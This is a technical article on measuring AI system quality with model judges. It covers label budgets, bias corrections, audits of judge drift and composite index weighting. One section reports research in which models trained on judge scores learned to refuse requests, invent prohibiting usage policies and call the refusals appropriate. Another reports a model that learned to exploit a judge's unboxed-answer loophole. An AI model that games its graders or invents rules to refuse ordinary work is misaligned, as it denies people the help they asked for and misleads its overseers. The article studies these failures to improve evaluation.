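This worst case can happen when a weaker model grades better ones against its own answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the better models are right wherever the judge is right. Any additional correct answers they give are on questions the judge got wrong, so they count as disagreements and the best model gets the lowest score. By contrast, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it preserved the ranking of models almost perfectly.

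Youden's J is a better guide than agreement. If J is positive, ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J. In the example, these limits are 0.35 and 0.60, and the actual value is 0.385. The factor was also usually much closer to the lower limit in Dorner and colleagues' experiments.

### Start with a pilot

A team needs rough values of θ and ρ² before it can decide how many labels to buy. It can estimate both by labelling a small random sample and running the judge on the same cases. These pilot labels also count towards the final estimate.

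Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten good and ten bad cases, which is enough for a first look but not for a decision. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would pass all ten good cases about 35% of the time and so appear perfect on them. Angelopoulos and colleagues label the first 200 cases. Even with 200, the factor of 1.63 in the example could plausibly range from about 1.4 to 2.1.

### How many labels for a given interval

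For a 95% interval of plus or minus h, the tuned estimate needs about

n = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) × (1 − ρ²) / h²

real labels if verdicts are plentiful. With real labels alone, the factor (1 − ρ²) drops out. The table gives the number of randomly chosen labels needed for an interval of plus or minus five points, using the example judge.

| True success rate | Real labels alone | Tuned prediction-powered | Rogan-Gladen |
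|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 240 | 640 |
| 60% | 369 | 227 | 589 |
| 80% | 246 | 163 | 487 |
| 90% | 138 | 105 | 435 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. A team that only needs to know the success rate to within ten points could label about 90 to 100 cases and do without the judge.

Lee and colleagues say that the Rogan-Gladen correction needs far fewer labels. For a judge with the same error rates and a raw score of 30%, they say that about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide in total. This is a poor basis for planning because it is a special case. The judge wrongly passes 30% of bad cases, so a raw score of 30% implies a success rate of zero, and the method cuts off the half of the interval below zero. Even for this case the figure looks optimistic, since their published formula gives an interval of 0% to 13% with 100 good and 100 bad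 cases.

Comparing two systems takes more labels, because both estimates have errors. Landesberg and Narayan give a planning formula for the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time:

detectable difference = (0.84 + 1.96) × √2 × standard error.

With the example's standard error of 1.94 points, the smallest difference between two systems that the team could reliably detect is 7.7 points. To detect a five-point difference, the team would need about 930 labels on each system, or about 1,500 without the judge. Grading both systems on the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because some of the errors are then shared and cancel out.

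### Which cases to label

**Good and bad cases.** The Rogan-Gladen correction allows a team to choose how many good and bad cases it labels. For judges with low error rates, Lee and colleagues recommend roughly

bad cases / good cases = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)],

where p is the raw judge score on the unlabelled cases. In the example p is 0.69, so the rule gives 175 bad cases and 225 good ones, instead of the random sample's 160 and 240, and narrows the interval by less than 1%. With a raw score of 30%, the rule would call for four bad cases for every good one, which could matter more.

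Nobody knows which cases are good until someone has labelled them, so the rule is most useful when a team already has a stock of labelled cases. Using the rule with the prediction-powered estimate would cause bias.

**Groups.** In *stratified* sampling, the team divides the cases into groups, such as refunds and technical faults, and labels some from each. It then weights each group's estimate by the group's share of all cases. This prevents a sample that happens to include hardly any refunds. Shen and colleagues group cases by the judge's confidence, and one of their options collects more labels in groups where the outcomes are less certain. The factor-of-two limit still applies within any group that meets its conditions. Dorner and colleagues treated MMLU's 57 subjects as groups and had GPT-4 grade two stronger models, and the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

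**Cases where the judge is unsure.** *Active* sampling gives each case its own chance of being labelled. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best chance is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 100%. If the judge gives a reliable probability g that a case is good, its expected squared error is g(1 − g). A case with g = 0.5 should therefore be labelled about five times as often as one with g = 0.99.

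The estimate starts from the judge's score for every case. For each labelled case, it adds the difference between the real label and the judge's score, divided by that case's chance of selection. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the judge's confidence is misleading, provided every case has some chance of selection. A team should still set a minimum chance, because a very small one magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge is confidently wrong about a labelled case that had a 1% chance of selection, that error is multiplied by 100.

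Active sampling often saves only a modest number of labels. Suppose the judge guessed at random on half the cases and found the other half much easier, with the same average error as in the example. Active sampling would then need about 14% fewer labels than random sampling. Without a confidence score, active sampling would save almost nothing in the example, because the judge's passes and fails are about equally reliable.

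Angelopoulos and colleagues also found that active sampling was only slightly better than labelling a fixed share at random on a question-answering task with human labels. A version given the judge's true errors did much better on several datasets, so the main weakness was that the judge's confidence predicted its errors poorly.

Evaluators comparing many models must also decide which pairs of answers to show to people. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the optimal probability of labelling each combination of prompt and model pair within a fixed budget.

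### Dividing the budget between verdicts and labels

Landesberg and Narayan derive a *square-root rule* for dividing a budget. At the best division, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether the team spends it on verdicts or on labels. For the two-part variance above, the rule is

share of judged cases to label = √(cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × √[(1 − ρ²)/ρ²].

Suppose a label costs 5 dollars and a verdict costs 2 cents. With a ρ² of 0.385, the team should label about 8% of the cases it judges. On a budget of 2,000 dollars, it can then buy about 4,770 verdicts and 380 labels, which give an interval of plus or minus 4.0 points. If it spent the whole budget on labels, it would get 400 labels and an interval of plus or minus 4.8 points.

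The exact share of cases labelled matters little. The original example had real labels for only 4% of its cases and would have cost about 2,200 dollars at these prices. Spending the same money according to the rule would reduce the standard error only from 1.94 to 1.92 points, so a rough pilot is good enough for choosing the share.

A team can also check afterwards whether it divided its budget well between labels and verdicts. At the best division, the share of the budget spent on labels equals the share of the variance that comes from having a limited number of them. In one of Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, which used 50 labels and 1,000 verdicts, the labels accounted for about 90% of the variance but only about 44% of the budget. The best division would have been to label 17% of cases instead of 5%. The labels in that experiment came from GPT-5 and cost only 16 times as much as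 a verdict, so the 17% figure does not apply to human labels.

A set of labels is worth making larger if it can correct the scores of several systems. With four systems, the best ratio of labels to prompts doubles, provided the same correction is valid for all four.

### When to skip the judge

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a condition for using real labels alone. If the team first adjusts the judge's scores to match the real labels as closely as possible, the judge is not worth its price when

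ρ² ≤ cost of a verdict / (cost of a verdict + cost of a label).

At 2 cents and 5 dollars, the threshold is only 0.4%, so almost any judge passes. But the condition ignores the work of building and checking the judge. A more useful figure is the cost of reaching a given precision with the judge, as a share of the cost with labels alone. At the best division of the budget, it is

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(r × ρ²))²,

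where r is the cost of a verdict divided by the cost of a label. For the example judge this is 68%, a saving of about 640 dollars on a 2,000-dollar evaluation. For Im's main judge it is 99.6%, a saving of about 8 dollars, which would not pay for writing the prompt.

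## How to check that a correction holds for another system or a later date

The corrections described so far use labels on answers from the system whose score they correct. Because labels are expensive, teams often reuse a correction on the next version of the system, a competitor's system or next month's conversations. Landesberg and Narayan point out that reusing a correction can fail even if the prompts stay the same, because a new system writes different answers and the judge may make different mistakes on them.

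Suppose the judge from the 400-case example grades a new agent whose failures are harder to spot, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The new agent still solves 60% of its cases. The judge now passes 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 70% of them, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, about 67%. The team would report a seven-point improvement even though the solve rate had not changed.

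### Length, style and kinship

Of the features that can distort a judge's scores, answer length is the easiest to deal with because a program can measure it. When Landesberg and Narayan added answer length to a correction based on the judge's score, the share of system pairs it ranked correctly rose from 91.8% to 94.4%. Tone, confidence and layout can also distort scores but are harder to measure.

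A correction may also fail to carry over when the judge and the new system are related models. The judge may score answers like its own too highly, and it may approve the system's errors because it has learned the same falsehoods. A correction learned on an unrelated system would not account for either effect.

### Systems that learn to please the judge

The problem is worse when developers train a system on the judge's scores, because training then favours whatever the judge overrates. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. They compared the training judge's scores with those from gpt-oss-120b, a larger OpenAI model they used as their "gold standard".

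When the training judge gave a score without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the gold-standard scores began to fall. A correction learned before training would have become less accurate as training went on.

Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. Their gold-standard scores rose too, so these judges had seemed to solve the problem. Using such refusals, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The benchmark's judge was GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the training.

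No people rated these answers, but someone who asked for a story is unlikely to prefer an invented policy. A second model judge is therefore a poor check on a system trained to score well with the first. Testing the judge beforehand on a fixed set of answers would not have been enough either, because the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold standard almost equally well after fine-tuning.

A flaw in the judge may also do no harm until a system starts to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured, every ten training steps, how much the share of a model's answers that were wrong but accepted by the judge had risen from the start. One test used a judge that accepted any answer without a box around the final result. The model began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another run, a model not seeded with unboxed answers produced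 only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. An audit before training could easily miss a flaw like this, so developers who train on a judge's scores need fresh real labels during and after training.

Choosing between versions by judge score has a milder form of the same effect. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts, and the judge's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of two points. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge will overrate the highest-scoring prompt by an average of about 3.7 points more than a typical one. The team should check the winner with labels it did not use to choose it.

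### When the judge changes

A correction can also fail because the judge has changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a different explanation for each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed the problem.

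Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If scores have shifted but the items are still in the same order, a new correction is enough. If the order has changed, the team should rescore the old items with the new judge. If the judge has stopped distinguishing between items, the team should not use it. They propose a test of about 200 judge calls to tell these cases apart, although they set its thresholds after seeing some of the data. The test has to use the team's own kind of task, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad.

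A newer judge is not necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 gave a robust improvement.

Providers can change a model without notice, so a team may not know whether a change in scores comes from the judge or the system. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing old, human-labelled items into the judge's regular work. Those items never change, so if their scores move beyond normal variation, the judge has changed. If their scores stay within that range while the judge's errors on new cases grow, the system or its users have probably changed.

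These fixed items need to resemble the current cases. Zhang and Yang's new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on items built for testing but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals, and the 0.11 could have been due to chance.

If a team replaces the judge, it can run the new judge on its old labelled cases and calculate a new correction without collecting more human labels. It can then mark a break in the published series. A new system requires new human labels because nobody has checked its answers.

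### A true gain that looks like a loss

Small differences in the judge's accuracy can matter when a team compares two versions of a system. Schultzberg gives the example of a good judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.85. On the new version's answers, the judge's sensitivity is three points lower.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 63% | 65% |
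| Good answers passed | 0.63 × 0.90 = 56.70% | 0.65 × 0.87 = 56.55% |
| Bad answers passed | 0.37 × 0.05 = 1.85% | 0.35 × 0.05 = 1.75% |
| Raw judge score | 58.55% | 58.30% |

The true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. With equal error rates, it would have appeared as a gain of 0.85 × 2.0, or 1.7 points. The lower sensitivity subtracts 0.03 × 65, or 1.95 points. Any drop in sensitivity of more than about 2.6 points would have made the gain appear as a loss.

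Judging more tasks makes the wrong conclusion more likely. For a true gain of 1.6 points from a base of 60%, Schultzberg finds that a test with 1,000 tasks per version would show a loss 58% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a test with 10,000 tasks per version would show a loss about 76% of the time.

If the team knows only that each error rate differs by at most three points between the versions, the true change could be anywhere from (−0.25 − 3) / 0.85 to (−0.25 + 3) / 0.85, or from −3.8 to +3.2 points. To narrow this range, it needs real labels from both versions. It may need a lot of them: detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.87 in 80% of tests takes about 1,800 good cases from each version. (Even then, the team would know only that the answers had improved, not that customers would benefit.)

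### One calibration set for two systems

Fiedler tested the common shortcut of labelling one system's answers and using the resulting error rates for two systems. Qwen 2.5 7B was the existing system with labels, and Gemma 3 12B was the challenger without any. In large samples, the Rogan-Gladen correction then misstates the challenger's success rate by

error = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J.

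Here θ is the challenger's true success rate, each difference is the judge's rate on the challenger minus its rate on the labelled system, and J is the value for the labelled system. The error is proportional to 1/J. If the part in square brackets is −0.02, the error is −2.4 points when J is 0.85 and −20 points when J is 0.10.

The formula for comparing the two systems is even simpler, because the shared specificity cancels out:

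corrected difference = raw difference / J.

As long as J is positive, a shared correction cannot change which system is ahead. If the wrong system leads on raw scores, the correction widens its lead.

This happened with the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, passed 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers and 98.8% of Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

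| Method | Biology (truth: +4.8) | Maths (truth: +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was actually ahead, and the whole interval was on the wrong side of zero. Labelling each system separately removed this false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was too wide to be useful even with twice as many labels. The tuned estimate used as many labels in total as the shared correction, split between the two systems. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value.

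### Comparing J between systems

Fiedler recommends checking J for each system and the difference in J between them. Both diagnostics need intervals and some labels from each system. The biology results gave clear reason to doubt that a correction for one system would hold for the other. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a difference of −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13).

In maths, the shared correction put Gemma confidently behind Qwen when the two systems were almost equal. A team might have concluded that sharing labels was safe, because J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference (−0.25 to +0.02) included zero. With a better judge, Gemma 4 31B, the difference in J was only −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08), but the shared comparison was still confidently wrong, at −5.7 points (−10.6 to −1.0).

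An interval that includes zero also includes other values. In the first maths comparison, for example, the data were compatible with both no difference in J and a difference of a quarter.

J can also be identical for two systems even though the judge is harsher on one of them. Suppose sensitivity is five points lower on the challenger and specificity is five points higher. The two changes cancel in J, but both lower the challenger's score. With a J of 0.50, the formula above gives an error of −10 points whatever the challenger's success rate. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and use the formula to calculate how large an error their intervals still allow.

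### The transport audit

Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct check, the *transport audit*, which tests whether the correction gives the right average on the new system. It has five steps:

1. **Fit a curve.** Use labelled cases from the original system to estimate the average real label at each judge score. Their method does not allow the curve to fall as the judge's score rises. With pass-or-fail verdicts there are only two values, which in the 400-case example are 0.82 for a pass and 0.18 for a fail.
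2. **Label fresh cases.** Choose 50 to 200 cases at random from each new system or period.
3. **Calculate the residuals.** For each case, subtract the curve's prediction from the real label.
4. **Test the average.** Use a t-test to check whether the average residual differs from zero. When auditing several systems, use a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms.
5. **Decide.** If the audit finds no error, reuse the curve. If it finds one, fit a new curve with labels from the new system, or refuse to state a level, meaning an absolute score such as 63%. A failed audit may also be a reason to withdraw a score already published.

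Suppose a team labels 100 of a new agent's cases. The judge passed 70, of which 50 were good, and failed 30, of which 5 were good. The curve predicts 70 × 0.82 + 30 × 0.18, or about 63 good cases, but only 55 are good. The average residual is −7.6 points, with a standard error of 4.3. The t-statistic is −1.74 and the p-value is about 0.08, so the agent passes the audit at the usual 5% threshold. But the 95% interval runs from −16 to +1 points, so the curve could still be badly wrong.

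An audit can fail even when the judge's error rates are the same for the new system. If the new agent solves 70% of its cases, for example, the curve predicts only 64%, because a pass is more likely to be right when the agent is better. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right answer here because it does not depend on the share of good cases. When Landesberg and Narayan changed that share in the calibration set, their own method was off by up to 14 points. After a failed audit, the team should use the new labels to check whether sensitivity and specificity have also changed.

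### Results on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested the audit on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. They fitted the curve to answers from Llama 3.3 70B and audited four other systems: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a Llama model told to confuse and mislead the user.

The first three systems passed. The deliberately unhelpful one failed with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the curve had overrated it. Landesberg and Narayan declined to state a level for it but still ranked it last.

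With labels on 5% of the prompts, their method ordered 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The average across all their settings was 94%. These results are less impressive given that the raw judge scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly and four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system. The correction did more to improve the scores themselves, reducing the typical error from 8.3 points to 2.6 when the unhelpful system was left out.

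The experiment's "oracle", GPT-5, used the same prompt as the judge and came from the same developer, so the residuals measured how far two OpenAI models disagreed, not how far the judge disagreed with people. If both models overrate confident but wrong answers equally, the average residual is zero and the audit misses the error. The experiment therefore did not test whether the three systems that passed would also pass with labels from experts or customers. Liu and colleagues' invented policies fooled several model judges at once, which shows that judges can share errors.

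A smaller experiment used real unit tests, which run a program and check its output. The curve came from GPT-4o's programs, 87.4% of which passed their tests. Two versions of GPT-4o with different instructions had almost the same pass rate and passed the audit. A system told to write faulty code failed the audit with a residual of −28 points. GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge, failed with a residual of −6.5 points (p = 0.006).

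In the last failure, the audit caught a real error, but the experiment is weak evidence for Landesberg and Narayan's explanation that the error came from a model judging its own work. 80.9% of GPT-4o mini's programs passed their tests, 6.5 points below GPT-4o's rate. A judge that could barely tell good code from bad would produce the same residual for any system with that pass rate, and Landesberg and Narayan report a J of only 0.05 for judging code.

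### Errors that a small audit misses

The unhelpful systems were easy to catch because the errors were so large. For smaller errors, the smallest one that an audit detects 80% of the time is about

detectable error = 2.8 × (standard deviation of the residuals) / √(number of labels).

For the judge in the 400-case example, the standard deviation is about 0.38. The table treats the curve as exact, so a real audit would do slightly worse.

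| Fresh labels | Error detected 80% of the time | Chance of missing a five-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 points | 85% |
| 100 | 11 points | 74% |
| 200 | 8 points | 55% |
| 400 | 5 points | 26% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2% |

An audit with 200 labels, the top of the recommended range, would miss a five-point error more than half the time. Auditing four systems with the stricter threshold raises the detectable error at 200 labels from about eight points to nine. Graded labels usually vary less than pass-or-fail labels, so they need smaller samples. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.20, an audit with 200 labels can detect a four-point error.

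The audit also tests only the average. If the curve is ten points too high for long conversations and ten points too low for an equal number of short ones, the new system passes. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately for different groups of users and ranges of judge scores, although each group then has fewer labels. They also recommend a check that needs no labels. If more than 5% of the new system's scores fall outside the range on which the team fitted the curve, the curve may not apply to them.

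A team that wants positive evidence that its correction still works can use an *equivalence test*. The team decides in advance how large an error it can tolerate, and reuses the correction only if the whole 90% interval for the average residual lies within that limit. The agent in the example above would fail with a tolerance of five points. With this test, a small sample counts against reuse because it gives a wide interval. For the example judge, a correction with no error would need about 500 fresh labels to pass 80% of the time.

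But 500 labels on the new system would also give a tuned prediction-powered estimate to within about 3.4 points either way, without the old correction. Small audits are therefore useful mainly for catching large failures. If a decision depends on a difference of a few points, it is better to use the fresh labels to estimate the new system's score directly.

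## How to weight judged and measured results in a composite score

Evaluators often combine several results into a *composite score*:

composite = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the score on component i, such as the share of customers' problems an agent solves. The *importance weight* wᵢ is how much that component matters to the people who use the composite, and these weights add up to 1. If a component has both measured and judged results, the evaluator also needs an *evidential weight* for each source, which is how much to trust that source when estimating the component's score.

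Data can show that an evidential weight is wrong, because some sources turn out to be less accurate than others. Making policy compliance count for 30% of an agent's score is a decision about what the company wants, so data can't show that 30% is the right weight. Giving every component the same weight, as the User-Sim Index does, is also a decision about what the company wants.

### Should a judged component count for less?

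Suppose a company cares most about solving problems, but only a model judge has scored that component. Programs have measured the other two.

| | Importance weight | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (judged) | 50% | 80 | 65 |
| Policy compliance (measured) | 30% | 60 | 75 |
| Speed (measured) | 20% | 60 | 70 |
| Composite | | 70 | 69 |
| Composite with the judged component cut to 25% | | 65 | 71 |

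There is a reasonable case for reducing the weight of judged results. If the judge overrates System X by ten points, the composite is five points too high when judged results count for 50%, but only two and a half points too high when they count for 25%. Developers also gain less from a system that has learned to please the judge.

The company still thinks solving problems is half of what matters, but after the cut, compliance and speed make up 75% of the composite. System Y wins because the composite now measures something else, even though nobody has learned anything new about either system. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns that weighting by data quality tends to favour whatever is easy to measure.

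A better remedy is to keep the weight at 50% and widen the interval. If the judge's bias has a standard deviation of 6 points and is independent for the two systems, it adds 0.5 × 6 × √2, or 4.2 points, to the uncertainty in the difference between them. System X's one-point lead then has a 95% interval of about −7 to +9, so the company can't tell which system is better.

A statistician could object that judged scores should at least be shrunk towards the average, because an extreme score from an unreliable judge is probably partly error. Suppose true solve rates vary between systems with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The best estimate of a system's true rate then keeps 8² / (8² + 6²), or 64%, of its score's distance from 70. System X's 80 becomes 76.4 and System Y's 65 becomes 66.8. System Y then leads in the composite by 1.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4.

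The argument for cutting the judged component's weight is right that differences in that component should count for less. Shrinkage also achieves this, but it does so by changing the estimates, without making speed more important. Its effect disappears when real labels arrive, whereas a reduced importance weight stays reduced until someone remembers to change it.

When a composite score is used only to forecast one outcome, such as whether customers will renew their contracts, its weights have no meaning beyond how well they predict that outcome. An unreliable component should therefore get a smaller weight.

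### Judged and measured results on different cases

Evidential weights are easiest to set when the judge has also graded the cases with real labels, because λ then provides them. At two cents a verdict, running a judge on 400 labelled conversations costs 8 dollars, so a team that can do this should. Some teams can't, for example because their real results come from phone calls that nobody recorded.

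Suppose the real success rate is 60% on 400 cases, and a judge passes 69% of 10,000 other cases of the same kind. With weight w on the judge,

combined estimate = (1 − w) × real rate + w × judged rate.

If sampling error were the only problem, the variance of this estimate would be (1 − w)² × V_R + w² × V_J, where V_R and V_J are the sampling variances of the real and judged rates. The variance is smallest at

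w = V_R / (V_R + V_J).

V_R is 0.6 × 0.4 / 400 = 0.000600 and V_J is 0.69 × 0.31 / 10,000 = 0.000021. Because this calculation treats the judge's 10,000 verdicts as real labels, the judge gets 97% of the weight. The combined estimate is 68.7%, with a 95% interval of 67.8% to 69.6%.

To allow for the judge's bias, assume that the judged rate equals the true rate plus a bias b plus sampling error. Nobody knows b for this system, but over many similar systems it averages zero with standard deviation τ. The expected squared error is now (1 − w)² × V_R + w² × (V_J + τ²), so

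w = V_R / (V_R + V_J + τ²).

With τ at 6 points, τ² is 0.0036, much larger than either sampling variance. The judge's weight falls to 14%, and the estimate falls to 61.3%.

| Allowance for bias, τ (points) | Judge's weight | Estimate | 95% interval | Real labels the verdicts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 68.7% | 67.8% to 69.6% | 11,220 |
| 2 | 59% | 65.3% | 62.2% to 68.4% | 570 |
| 3 | 39% | 63.5% | 59.8% to 67.3% | 260 |
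| 6 | 14% | 61.3% | 56.8% to 65.7% | 66 |
| 10 | 6% | 60.5% | 55.8% to 65.2% | 24 |

The last column is θ(1 − θ) / (V_J + τ²), with the true rate θ assumed to be 60%. More verdicts shrink V_J but don't change τ², so with τ at 6 points even a million verdicts would be worth only 67 real labels. An engineer could probably check 67 cases in a few days.

### Where the bias figure comes from

The weighting depends almost entirely on τ, which the team can't estimate from the two rates alone. If the team treated the nine-point gap as the judge's bias and subtracted it, the judged rate would become 60%, the same as the measured rate, and the 10,000 verdicts would add no information.

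The gap between the two rates can show that the allowance, τ, is too small. If τ is 2 points, the gap should have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so a gap of nine points would be very surprising. If τ is 6 points, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and a gap of nine is unremarkable.

The best source is earlier work in which the same judge graded labelled cases from similar systems. Suppose a team has 200 such cases from each of five earlier versions, and the judge's score was too high by 1, 12, −4, 8 and 3 points. The calculation then has three steps:

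1. **Remove the average.** The judge was too generous by 4 points on average, so the judged rate becomes 65%.
2. **Remove the noise.** The five figures have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, but about 3 points of sampling error in each accounts for some of that. The bias itself varies by about √(6.2² − 3²), or 5.4 points.
3. **Add the uncertainty in the average.** Five versions fix the average only to within a standard error of 2.8 points. The allowance is therefore √(5.4² + 2.8²), or about 6.1 points.

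The combined estimate is then 60.7%. Five versions are too few to estimate a spread precisely, so the 95% interval for the 6.2-point spread runs from about 4 to 18 points. That uncertainty makes little difference here, because the combined estimate only moves between about 60% and 62% across the interval. When the estimate moves a lot, the team should report its range.

The earlier systems also have to be similar. Fiedler's judge was off by less than seven points in maths and biology but scored 39 points too high in law, so a τ set from those two subjects would have been far too small for law. A team with no earlier audits can ask people who know the judge how far off it might be. If they are 95% sure it is within 12 points either way, τ is about 6, although this is only a guess.

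### Power priors

In 1976, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed the same kind of bias allowance for medical researchers who wanted to add data from old trials to a new one. He also listed conditions for using the old data, one of which was that both trials had assessed their patients in the same way. Judged and measured results fail that condition by definition, which is a reason to choose a larger τ.

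The *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, discounts borrowed data more directly. In Bayesian statistics, the *likelihood* is the probability of the observed results for each possible true rate. The power prior raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

belief about θ ∝ likelihood of real results × (likelihood of judged results)^a₀ × initial belief.

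At a₀ = 0 the judged results have no influence, and at a₀ = 1 each judged case counts as much as a real one. For pass-or-fail results and a vague initial belief, the estimate is approximately

(real successes + a₀ × judge's passes) / (real cases + a₀ × judged cases).

With a₀ = 0.006, the 10,000 judged cases count as 60, and the estimate is (240 + 41.4) / 460, or 61.2%. This is almost the same answer as before because, in large samples, the two methods agree when

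a₀ = V_J / (V_J + τ²),

which is about 0.006 in the example.

The power prior is easy to explain to people who have to approve it ("each verdict counts as one 170th of a real label"), but it is also easy to misuse. A team can generate more verdicts whenever it likes, whereas an old medical trial has a fixed number of patients. If the team keeps a₀ at 0.006 and judges 100,000 cases, those verdicts count as 600 real labels and the estimate rises to 65.4%, even though the judge is no more accurate. The formula with τ prevents this. A team that prefers a power prior should reduce a₀ as the number of verdicts grows.

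Some versions estimate a₀ from the data, but one real rate and one judged rate provide only a single comparison, which is very little to estimate it from.

### Who grades the Intelligence Index

Most published composites use different kinds of evidence for different components, so importance weights matter more in them than pooling does. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a good example because the company publishes both the weights and the grading methods. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine components in four equally weighted categories.

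| Component | Category | Weight | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | Program checks the final state of simulated business apps |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | Program runs each task's tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | 15% | Program runs each task's tests |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Science | 10% | Grading server scores numbers, formulas and code |
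| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | Program runs tests, and a judge applies a rubric |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | General | 15% | Judge compares the answer with a reference answer |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | Judge compares the answer with a reference answer |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | Judge applies a rubric |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 15% | Judges apply a rubric and compare pairs of submissions |

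The first three components rely entirely on program checks and together carry 30% of the weight. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, probably brings this to 40%. A program can check the kinds of answers it asks for, although Artificial Analysis does not explicitly say that no model helps grade them. The other 60% involves model judges: 15% alongside tests, 25% with a reference answer, and 20% with only a rubric or a rival submission.

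These judged components don't all need the same allowance for bias. Deciding whether an answer matches a reference answer is usually much easier than deciding which of two business reports has the better analysis. The right allowance for FrontierCode is harder to determine, because an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero and the published weights don't separate the effect of the tests from that of the judge.

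Program checks are not perfect either. The November update regraded every model on CritPt after its creators improved the grader.

If Artificial Analysis removed every component that involves a judge, its index would be better measured but would mostly test science. The four remaining components would keep their relative weights of 5, 10, 15 and 10, so science would rise from 25% of the index to 62.5%, knowledge work would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and general knowledge would disappear.

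Artificial Analysis already publishes a similar total for privacy. In its launch announcement, the company says that 60% of version 5 uses private tests or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For version 4.3, it published a table that marked each component as private or not and gave a total of 45%. The same table could include the measured share, which by the count above rose from 35% in version 4.3 to 40% in version 5. The two shares describe different properties, since keeping a test private makes a model less likely to have seen the answers but doesn't make the judge more accurate.

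### How AA-Briefcase turns verdicts into points

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks based on multi-week business projects, and its score is converted several times before it enters the index. First, judge models decide whether each submission passes each check in a rubric. A program then compares two systems' rubric results and records a winner. This is a *synthetic match*, because no judge compared the two submissions directly. Other judges compare pairs of submissions directly, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. A statistical model then combines all the wins and losses into an *Elo rating*, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

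The statistical model, Crowd-BT, allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong winner. In its standard form,

chance that the judge prefers A = η × P + (1 − η) × (1 − P),

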